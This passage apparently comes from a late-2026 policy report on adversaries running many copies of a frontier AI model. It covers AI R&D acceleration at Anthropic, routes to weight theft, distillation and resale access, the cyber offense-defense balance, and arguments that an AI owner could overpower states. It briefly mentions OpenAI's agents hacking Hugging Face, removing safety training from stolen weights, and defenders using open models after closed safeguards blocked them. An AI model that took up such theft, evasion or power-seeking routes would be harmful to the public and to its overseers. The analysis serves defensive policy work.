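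METR published its own assessment on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation with access to internal data and staff. It found that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The investigators' range for the overall speed-up was wider, about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

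Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others go faster too. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

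Users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which is far more than a doubling. The two figures don't quite describe the same work, because the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews about the newest model, while the doubling covers a year in which staff mostly used weaker ones. If they did describe the same work, Amdahl's formula would imply that about 45% of it had not sped up at all.

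Researchers also disagree about how much faster labour must become to double the rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and disputes an Anthropic estimate that would put the figure at around fortyfold. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work originally took half of everyone's time, even instant coding could at most double output (the bottom row of the table above). Others at METR disagree with him.

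The Decoder reports one such bottleneck at Anthropic, where human review of code now holds up the work. But METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, so the company may still be some way from any limit. Anthropic's agents became both more numerous and more capable over the year. Staff who moved from Claude Mythos 5 to the newest internal model reported twice the gain in productivity, which suggests that much of the improvement came from better models. These figures don't show what Anthropic would have gained from more copies of last year's model.

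### Which jobs grow with the number of copies?

Copies help most when the work splits into separate pieces, the model can do each piece at least some of the time, and a quick test shows whether it has succeeded. The second condition still rules out a lot of work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. More attempts would help only if some met that standard and someone could identify them.

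Searching for software flaws is the job in this report's opening example best suited to many copies. Copies can examine different programs at the same time, and running a program will often show whether a suspected flaw is real. A hundred thousand copies could plausibly search far more software than a thousand, at least until they ran out of programs worth searching or easy flaws to find. Defenders may or may not gain as much from the same search.

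Sifting intercepted messages is also easy to split among copies, since each can read its own batch. But if the model misunderstands a dialect or a code word, every copy will too, and a thousand reports may repeat the same error. Officials also have to read whatever the copies pass on. If they can deal with fifty reports a day, more copies can improve the choice of those fifty but can't raise the limit.

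Copies can produce thousands of drone designs and test them in simulation, but somebody still has to build and fly the prototypes, and the next round of design may depend on the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* relays the example of a drug whose effects appear only over decades of use, a longer delay that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

Military planning may gain least from having very large numbers of copies. Copies can work out routes, supplies and timetables in parallel, but the plan also depends on a guess about how the enemy will react, which no one can fully test before the operation begins. If one copy misjudges the enemy, the others will probably make the same mistake. A commander who treats agreement among a thousand copies as a thousand independent opinions will be far too confident in the plan.

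## How could an adversary get such a system?

The ways to get a highly capable model differ in what the adversary ends up with and how much the original developer can do about it afterwards.

| Route | What the adversary gets | Cost | How soon others notice | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | A model of its own | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a large training run, plus research | Large data centres are hard to hide, but the model's abilities may stay secret | There is no outside developer |
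| Stealing the weights | An exact copy | Unknown; a top state operation may have up to $1 billion | Possibly not for years | No |
| Distillation | An approximation | Perhaps a few million dollars for the answers, plus training | Sometimes while it is still going on | It can block further use but can't take back the answers |
| Downloading open weights | An exact copy of a model about four months behind the best | Nothing for the file | Perhaps never | No |
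| Buying access through an intermediary | Use of the model | Usage fees | The provider sees the requests but may not know the real customer | Yes |

With bought access, the copies run on the provider's chips. On every other route, the adversary has to find enough chips of its own.

### Building one

Few countries can afford to start from scratch. The largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI expects them to pass $1 billion by 2027, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. However, the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed in early 2025 to have trained a rival to the best American models for $6 million, according to a podcast episode on Chinese AI from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. That figure leaves out the research that came before the final training run.

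China has stayed fairly close behind the United States in AI despite having fewer chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so it is hard to say how well they would do alone.

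A government that builds its own model doesn't have to announce it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he thinks Chinese organisations may well have very strong models that they keep private. He gave no evidence of a particular model.

### Stealing the weights

The weights contain the results of the chips, data and research that made a model expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief who has them needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which is harder to keep secret than the weights. The thief can also remove the safety training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

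RAND interviewed 32 experts and drew up a scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each tied to a stronger kind of attacker. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises them as follows:

- **SL1** can probably stop amateurs.
- **SL2** can probably stop most professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or without a particular target.
- **SL3** can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
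- **SL4** can probably stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers.
- **SL5** could plausibly stop most of those powers' top-priority operations.

To set the levels, RAND listed 38 kinds of attack and asked experts how feasible each was for each kind of attacker. Eight were probably out of reach for the three weaker groups but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the upper levels are less certain. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), even SL5 is only a plausible defence, and it has to withstand an attacker with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. A state would not need to spend that much on every theft, because states reuse tools and access they have built up over years, which RAND notes can make each further operation much cheaper.

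Most leading laboratories were well below that level in May 2025. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which is working out how American laboratories could reach SL5. In a talk that month, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most of them were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was her personal estimate, since the companies don't publish their levels. It appears to be the latest public estimate for the whole industry, and the laboratories may have moved up since.

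Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack widely without a particular target, according to Anthropic documents quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic expected to need a higher standard to prevent theft by states. In the duplication scenario, the most likely thief is a state that has chosen a particular target.

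According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Bengio, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have come to light since. RAND, however, counts one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. In those cases the developer had already shared the model with outsiders, which may be why the later review doesn't count them as theft.

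The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most long-running intrusions by top-level state hackers go undiscovered for years. A developer might learn of a theft only when the stolen model turned up in use.

AI may also be making break-ins easier. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that in late July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron used Claude models to get into the accounts of some OpenAI users, including employees. They were looking for flaws to report to OpenAI for a reward. The break-in took less than three days, and one of the researchers, Mohan Pedhapati, thinks he would have needed two to three months without Claude. CBS News reports no access to weights, which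 a company should guard far more closely than user accounts. Still, RAND's levels depend on what attackers of a given size could do in 2024, and a small team can now do more.

An adversary might also steal algorithmic insights, the research findings that make training work better, instead of weights. These insights, which a later RAND report covers, are harder to protect because many people know them and they can leak in a conversation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recounts that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Stolen insights don't give the thief a working model, but they could save a country with its own chips months of research.

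### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Protecting a model's weights doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers. A developer can train a weaker model on those answers, or have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work or clean its training data. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

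In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google reported campaigns against their own models. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the exchanges with Claude totalled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. At $10 per million tokens, the GPT-5 price used in the second section, they would have cost $1.5 million to $4 million. Claude may have cost more, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training run.

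If this haul were split three ways, each laboratory's share would, on CNAS's figures, be about 8 to 21 times as large as the set of worked examples used to train DeepSeek's R1 model, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS describes the difference as orders of magnitude, but it is closer to one. Some of the exchanges may also have been useless for training.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American AI in a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026. He promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with American companies. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, he wrote that the resulting models match American ones on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Axios reports that he also argued their abilities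 may not hold up over time. The Chinese Embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

The list of accused companies then grew. In June, Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. 80,000 Hours cites a much higher Anthropic figure of more than 151 million messages in three months, which may cover a different period. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

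Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the best-known disputed case. In July 2026, amid speculation that the company had used American intellectual property to train it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese intellectual-property theft and said sanctions were possible. Moonshot says K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some frontier models at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If Anthropic's February account is right, Moonshot had collected a great many of Claude's answers, but that doesn't show how much K3 learned from them or whether Moonshot could have built it without them.

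*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, reports that American officials raised distillation with Chinese officials in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials replied that it is a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, but they made no concrete commitments. Reuters also notes that distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about research papers in which its staff described training on the output of OpenAI's models. Some Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

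### How much of the ability comes across?

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper system but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. A single skill may take little data to distill. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an existing Alibaba model. An adversary could do the same with any model it can download, rather than building one from scratch.

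The boldest estimate for Chinese AI as a whole comes from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, but its best models are only about six and a half months behind. The institute estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which would be like having four times as many chips. But half of 13 months is the entire difference between the expected lag and the real one, so distillation would leave nothing for better engineering and clever training methods to explain. That is hard to believe of companies that 80,000 Hours itself calls inventive.

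Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that answers from a frontier model give a new model a very efficient start in learning to reason, but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters much the same, while a US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed.

CNAS agrees with Washington, partly because these companies compete fiercely and would be unlikely to spend so much effort on something that didn't help. That is a fair reason to think distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much. CNAS admits that nobody can measure the effect from outside. A proper test would mean training a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Chinese models come closer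 to American ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles. That could be because coding skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese companies care more about coding.

The duplication scenario depends partly on which skills an adversary can copy by collecting a model's answers. An adversary that wants to find software flaws can collect answers on that subject, if the provider's safeguards don't block them. Running a long operation against an opponent who reacts is harder to learn this way, because no set of examples covers every surprise.

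### Waiting for a download

The cheapest way to get such a system is to wait for open-weight models to catch up. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. They trailed by 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, which matter more for this scenario than an average over many subjects.

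These figures measure how much earlier a closed model reached the level of a newly released open one. A country planning its defences needs to know how long it will be until anyone can download a model as good as today's best, but *How far behind are open models?* explains that only the past lag can be measured today. The past lag is a reasonable guide to the future one as long as companies keep publishing strong open models. 80,000 Hours notes that it is hard to make money that way, so some may stop.

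Suppose a closed model appears on 1 January that is far better than any before it at finding flaws in the software of power grids. If the past lag holds, an equally capable open-weight model will follow between May and August. Until then, a country without access to the closed model can't use a model this capable to test its own grid, but anyone who has built or stolen an equal can use it to attack. After that, the country can run such a model itself, but so can any criminal group with enough chips. If the country's power companies need a year to replace their old software, those groups will have the open-weight model for five to eight months before the work is finished.

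The country also never quite catches up, since the best closed models will have improved again by the time the open one arrives. The real gap may be wider than the published one, because developers use new models internally before they release them. A thief who took one of those would have a longer head start. A thief who took a model on its release day would have about four months, on Epoch AI's average, before anyone could download one as good. To stay ahead for longer, the thief would have to improve the stolen model or keep stealing newer ones. Slowing a theft therefore has some value even if the theft can't be prevented. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a defense meant to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, and a theft that took a year would probably yield a model no better than a free one.

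Developers can't recall published weights or control how people use them. Justin Cappos, a cyber security professor at New York University, told CBS News that an open-weight model's safeguards are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them so easily. But this lack of control also helps defenders. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in an open letter that defenders need models comparable to their attackers', and asked policymakers not to ban open weights.

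### Buying access through someone else

American providers limit who may use their models in China, but Chinese companies can get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Atlantic Council cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent each had a subsidiary in Singapore that got AI services from OpenAI and Google. A Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military includes all three parents. This access can still be legal, because the list restricts what the US Defense Department may buy and current export controls on AI do not extend to the subsidiaries.

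The providers have different policies. Google allows use in Singapore and Hong Kong as long as customers don't distil its models. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it says it can enforce its protections, but restricts access in mainland China and Hong Kong. In June it suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic limits access in China and Hong Kong and has reportedly acted against distillation through Singapore subsidiaries.

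An adversary could also buy unauthorised access through resellers. CNAS found that the leading reseller of access to Claude had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Resellers make it harder for a provider to know who is using its system, though most of their customers may only want help with programming or translation. The provider can still read the requests, so an adversary that used rented copies to attack a power grid would reveal its plans to a foreign company.

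The provider can also switch those copies off. Axios reported that in June 2026 the US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to shut off access for everyone. An adversary that depended on rented copies could lose them all in the middle of an operation. Rented copies are safer for work that looks like ordinary business and can be interrupted, such as writing code or drafting supply plans. An adversary can also collect their answers for distillation and keep them after the provider closes its account.

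The Atlantic Council compares the problem to the spyware trade, where companies set up subsidiaries abroad when one country tightened its rules. It recommends that the United States require resellers and business customers to disclose who really owns them. It also recommends working with allies, because rules that bind only three American companies would leave other sellers free to supply the same buyers.

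## Do extra copies help attackers more than defenders?

Attackers and defenders can both use copies to search software for flaws, which attackers use to break in and defenders can repair if they find them first. On the evidence up to November 2026, attackers gain more for now if both sides run ten times as many copies, because AI has sped up finding flaws far more than repairing them. Defenders may gain more later, but only if they can install the repairs on their machines.

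### How scale changes the balance

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains why the offence-defence balance may change as both sides spend more. Some writers treat the balance as a fixed ratio, which would be 3:1 if an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million. But suppose a country builds a wall along its border. An attacker can go round half a wall, so a country that can afford the whole wall gets far more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany took advantage of this in the Second World War. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

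"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" predicts that ground invasions and cyber attacks will follow the same pattern. When both sides invest little, extra investment helps the attacker, who can pick from many gaps. When both invest a lot, the defender has few gaps left to close, and extra investment helps the defender. Running more copies is a way of investing more, so the pattern should apply to copies too.

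*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* mentions other meanings of "balance" in cyber security, including the cost to each side, the damage an attack does and an aggressor's power to coerce. It suggests that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the goal is to strengthen defence either way. But a country facing an adversary with a hundred thousand copies does need to know whether running more copies of its own would help.

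### A hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of cyber attacks counts zero-days, the flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a country's software has N flaws. The attacker finds each with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each first with probability d. On average, the attacker then has:

**usable flaws = N × a × (1 − d)**

The table gives an invented example with 100 flaws.

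| | Attacker finds (a) | Defender fixes first (d) | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides weak | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Both sides moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Both sides strong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Only the attacker strong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 81 |

The attacker's stock of flaws almost triples as both sides improve from 0.1 to 0.5, then falls back to nine as they reach 0.9. The bottom row shows a country without the system, which leaves the attacker nine times as many flaws as a country that can match the attacker does.

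Extra copies also become less valuable to a strong attacker. If both sides are at 0.9 and the attacker improves to 0.99, it gains less than one more usable flaw on average. If the defender improves to 0.99 instead, the average number of flaws the attacker can use falls from nine to about one. This favors a defender who can reach 0.99, but a single flaw in the right place may be enough for a break-in. Against an attacker at 0.9, the defender has to reach almost 0.99 before the average number of usable flaws drops below one.

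The model assumes that each side finds flaws independently. In the duplication scenario, the two sides may well find the same flaws, especially if the attacker has stolen the defender's AI system. This overlap would help the defender. If both sides found the same 50 flaws and the defender fixed them all first, the attacker would have none left, compared with 25 in the table.

Another assumption is that no new flaws appear. In practice, developers add code all the time, and those who use AI agents add much more. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated searching would decisively favour defence only if defenders found a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

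The model's most generous assumption is that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice somebody has to write and install a repair. Suppose the defender finds 90% of the flaws but repairs only a tenth of those in time. Then d is 0.09, and an attacker at 0.9 has 82 usable flaws, one more than in the table's bottom row. A country with an excellent AI system but slow repairs would be no safer than a country with no system.

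*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats discovery and repair as separate investments, made by a defender who expects the attacker to respond. When repair gets cheaper, a defender who is paying for both should spend more on repair and less on discovery. In some cases, the defender's best choice is to spend enough to deter the attack altogether.

### What defenders found in 2026

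Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in it, while the public had no access to the model. Within weeks, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before.

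The totals then grew quickly. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. More than 33,000 of these were serious. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, only 33 organisations supplied figures, and they had released over 9,300 patches. That is about 7 patches for every 100 flaws, although one patch can repair several flaws. Anthropic expects the true number of flaws to be at least five times higher.

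The open-source results are easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a running count. The May figures in the table come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
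| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 3,500 new reports and patched about 530 flaws, or between six and seven reports for every patch. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only patched flaws. In May, 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported had been patched.

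Anthropic said the May figure was so low partly because many of the reports were recent and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. The first reason was weaker by November. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the November reports without having an outside firm check them, so some of the reported flaws may not have needed repair.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, a separate record of individual findings. Timing may explain part of the difference from 629, because the ledger names a flaw only after a waiting period. Duplicate entries also rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. However, Anthropic's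 *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so they are poor evidence of what outsiders have found.

The quality of the reports also varies, and every wrong one takes time that a maintainer could spend on repairs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), when professional testers checked 97 serious findings from Anthropic's new scanner for open-source projects, 85 met the standard for reporting, 11 were real but already known or repeated, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, called the reports as good as people's and sometimes better. But VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and were still assessing nine.

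It is also unclear how many of these flaws an attacker could use. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This suggests that a count of flaws greatly overstates the danger, but some flaws may have gone unused because defenders repaired them in time, and nobody can count the flaws that attackers have found and kept secret.

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos is better at this work than other models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he welcomes the discoveries but complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge them. If he is right about the model, the defenders' head start was smaller than it looked, because attackers could already have been using a model about as good.

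Repairs can be faster than this. Companies that used a publicly available Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies control their code, whereas open-source repairs usually go through outside volunteers. A government that owns its software and employs people who understand it could repair it just as quickly.

### From a patch to a protected machine

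A patch protects only the machines that install it. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers have changed the code, but eWeek reports the company's warning that users may not have installed the new version. Anthropic says the delay is often long but gives no figure.

Publishing a patch can increase the danger for a while. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what changed, and AI makes this faster. By convention, the finder of a flaw also publishes its details, either 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch comes out. A water company that updates its control computers every six months could therefore keep running the flawed version for up to about four and a half months after the details became public.

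Defenders can reduce this risk without waiting for patches. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and thorough records of network activity. One bank in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had broken into a customer's email.

### Who is ahead for now?

On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models capable of serious cyber attacks were only months from being widely available. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, the agencies expect these models to let a non-expert carry out a complex break-in that used to take a trained team. The piece lists hospitals, water and power companies, small banks and ports among the most exposed targets.

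The same piece reports that unnamed outside experts who examined the models did not consider the threat wholly new. The agencies' advice, to patch faster and control who can log in to what, was also familiar. These views are compatible, because if AI mostly finds old kinds of flaws, the old defences still work but defenders have to apply them faster and in more places. The agencies' timing also fits the previous section's lag of four to seven months, which would mean an open-weight model as good as April's Mythos Preview arrives between August and November.

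The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that in May Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal using a frontier model to find an unknown flaw, build a working attack and carry it out. The flaw let the attacker bypass two-factor authentication. The case shows that an attacker can complete every step with AI, though one case is little evidence of how common such attacks are.

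Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, thinks attackers have the advantage and may keep it for some time. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (working draft, July 2026), he argues that attackers have similar tools to defenders and will often find the same flaws before patches reach users. In 2005, as Garfinkel and Dafoe recount, he had argued that attackers were unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender had found, so searching for flaws did defenders little good. He now expects the two sides to find many of the same flaws, which should make searching more useful to defenders, but only if they finish the repairs first.

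Holley, at Mozilla, gives the most hopeful reply, arguing that software has a finite number of defects and that AI will eventually let developers remove them all. This outcome is a more extreme version of the "both sides strong" row of the table. Rescorla accepts that it may happen one day, but objects that Mozilla's success with Firefox is a poor guide to the near future, because Mozilla had Mythos before most attackers had anything like it. Mozilla also has paid engineers and can send updates directly to its users, unlike many owners of industrial equipment.

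Defenders may do better by removing exposed code than by hunting for individual flaws. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects. One was OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. Its developers responded with a version that blocks access to about 20% of the code before login. This reduces N in the table. If the flaws were spread evenly, cutting off a fifth of the code would reduce the 81 usable flaws in the bottom row to about 65, without anyone having to find them.

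AI could also rewrite old programs in languages that rule out some common flaws, as copies of Claude did when they moved Bun to Rust. Rescorla considers this promising because such rewrites used to be too expensive. Nobody yet knows whether the results are safer overall, since engineers can't carefully review so much new code and may have to trust the AI that wrote it.

The defenders' case therefore depends on using the time before equally capable models reach attackers. Sharing strong models more widely gives defenders more of that time, but The Next Web points out that it also gives adversaries more chances to copy the models.

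### When other people's repairs protect a country

A country can rely on others to find some of the flaws in its software. A ministry that runs Linux, Firefox and OpenSSH gets fixes made in other countries without paying for the search. For this shared software, even a country without a frontier model can have a fairly high d, as long as it installs the patches.

Local software gets much less help. A national tax system or a power company's own control program may have no users abroad, so foreign defenders have little reason to examine it and may not be allowed to see the code. An adversary with spare copies has a reason to examine it if it wants to attack that country. Small open-source projects could miss out too. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's free scanner is meant for established projects that matter to infrastructure and whose teams can already keep up with serious reports.

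In another invented example, 60 of a country's 100 flaws are in shared software and 40 are in local software, and the attacker finds 90% of both. Foreign defenders fix 90% of the shared flaws, but the country installs only half of those patches in time. It fixes 10% of the local flaws itself. The attacker can then use about 30 shared flaws and 32 local ones, or 62 in all. If the country installed every patch in time, the attacker could use only about five shared flaws, but the 32 local ones would remain.

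Flaws in widely shared software can be hard to fix at sites that run old equipment. If the manufacturer of a pump controller has stopped supporting it, nobody will write a patch. Even if a patch exists, the operator may have to shut down a water plant to install it, and may not have an engineer who can test it first. Extra copies of the AI system could help write and test patches, but people still have to decide when the plant can safely be shut down.

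*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar argument about organisations that lag behind in security. Defenders gain from rising investment only if they invest too. Some wealthy companies already pay for the best defences, but when only the attacker invests, the attacker gains the advantage. Rescorla wants governments to start with critical systems such as hospitals, power and water, and with widely used open-source software that has no large company behind it. Many of these are short of money, so a grant for engineers might protect them more than another list of flaws.

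### Missiles, drones and disease

Some attacks may never reach the stage at which extra investment favours defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a ship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, an average of two missiles get through when both sides fire ten, and 200 when both fire a thousand. The ship can't solve this by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe think it far from certain that the drones could cover all the airspace around a target.

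Attackers may also have the advantage with biological weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave this question to future work, but *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable AI model of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. A defender with the better model and more copies of it could still fail to protect people in time. Unlike a software patch, which costs almost nothing to copy, a treatment has to be tested, manufactured and delivered to each patient.

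Attackers face physical limits as well. Rescorla notes that the laboratory work can be difficult and dangerous, and he finds it hard to say how much AI adds to the threat. Because nobody can control how people use open-weight models, he expects most of the defence to take place in the physical world, through limits on dangerous materials and checks on who tries to buy them.

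## Could the owner overpower other states?

An adversary with many copies could probably overpower some countries that have no nuclear weapons and no strong ally, as long as it could also build the weapons its copies designed. A nuclear power would be much harder to defeat, because a single surviving submarine could destroy the adversary's cities. The main exception would be a sudden advance that let the adversary find or disable all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could react.

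Some writers expect more than this. They think the owner of a very advanced system could gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other state, nuclear powers included. Their argument has five premises:

1. The adversary runs enough copies to do the work of a vast number of scientists and engineers.
2. The copies achieve decades of progress in weapons research within a few years.
3. The adversary builds the new weapons in large numbers.
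4. The weapons defeat its rivals' armed forces and remove their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.
5. No rival catches up or intervenes in time.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes one of the boldest arguments that the owner could overpower other states. He imagines billions of automated scientists fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade, while robot factories turn out billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq, with the world's fourth-largest army, lost more than 3,000 tanks while the American-led coalition lost 31. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could be just as decisive.

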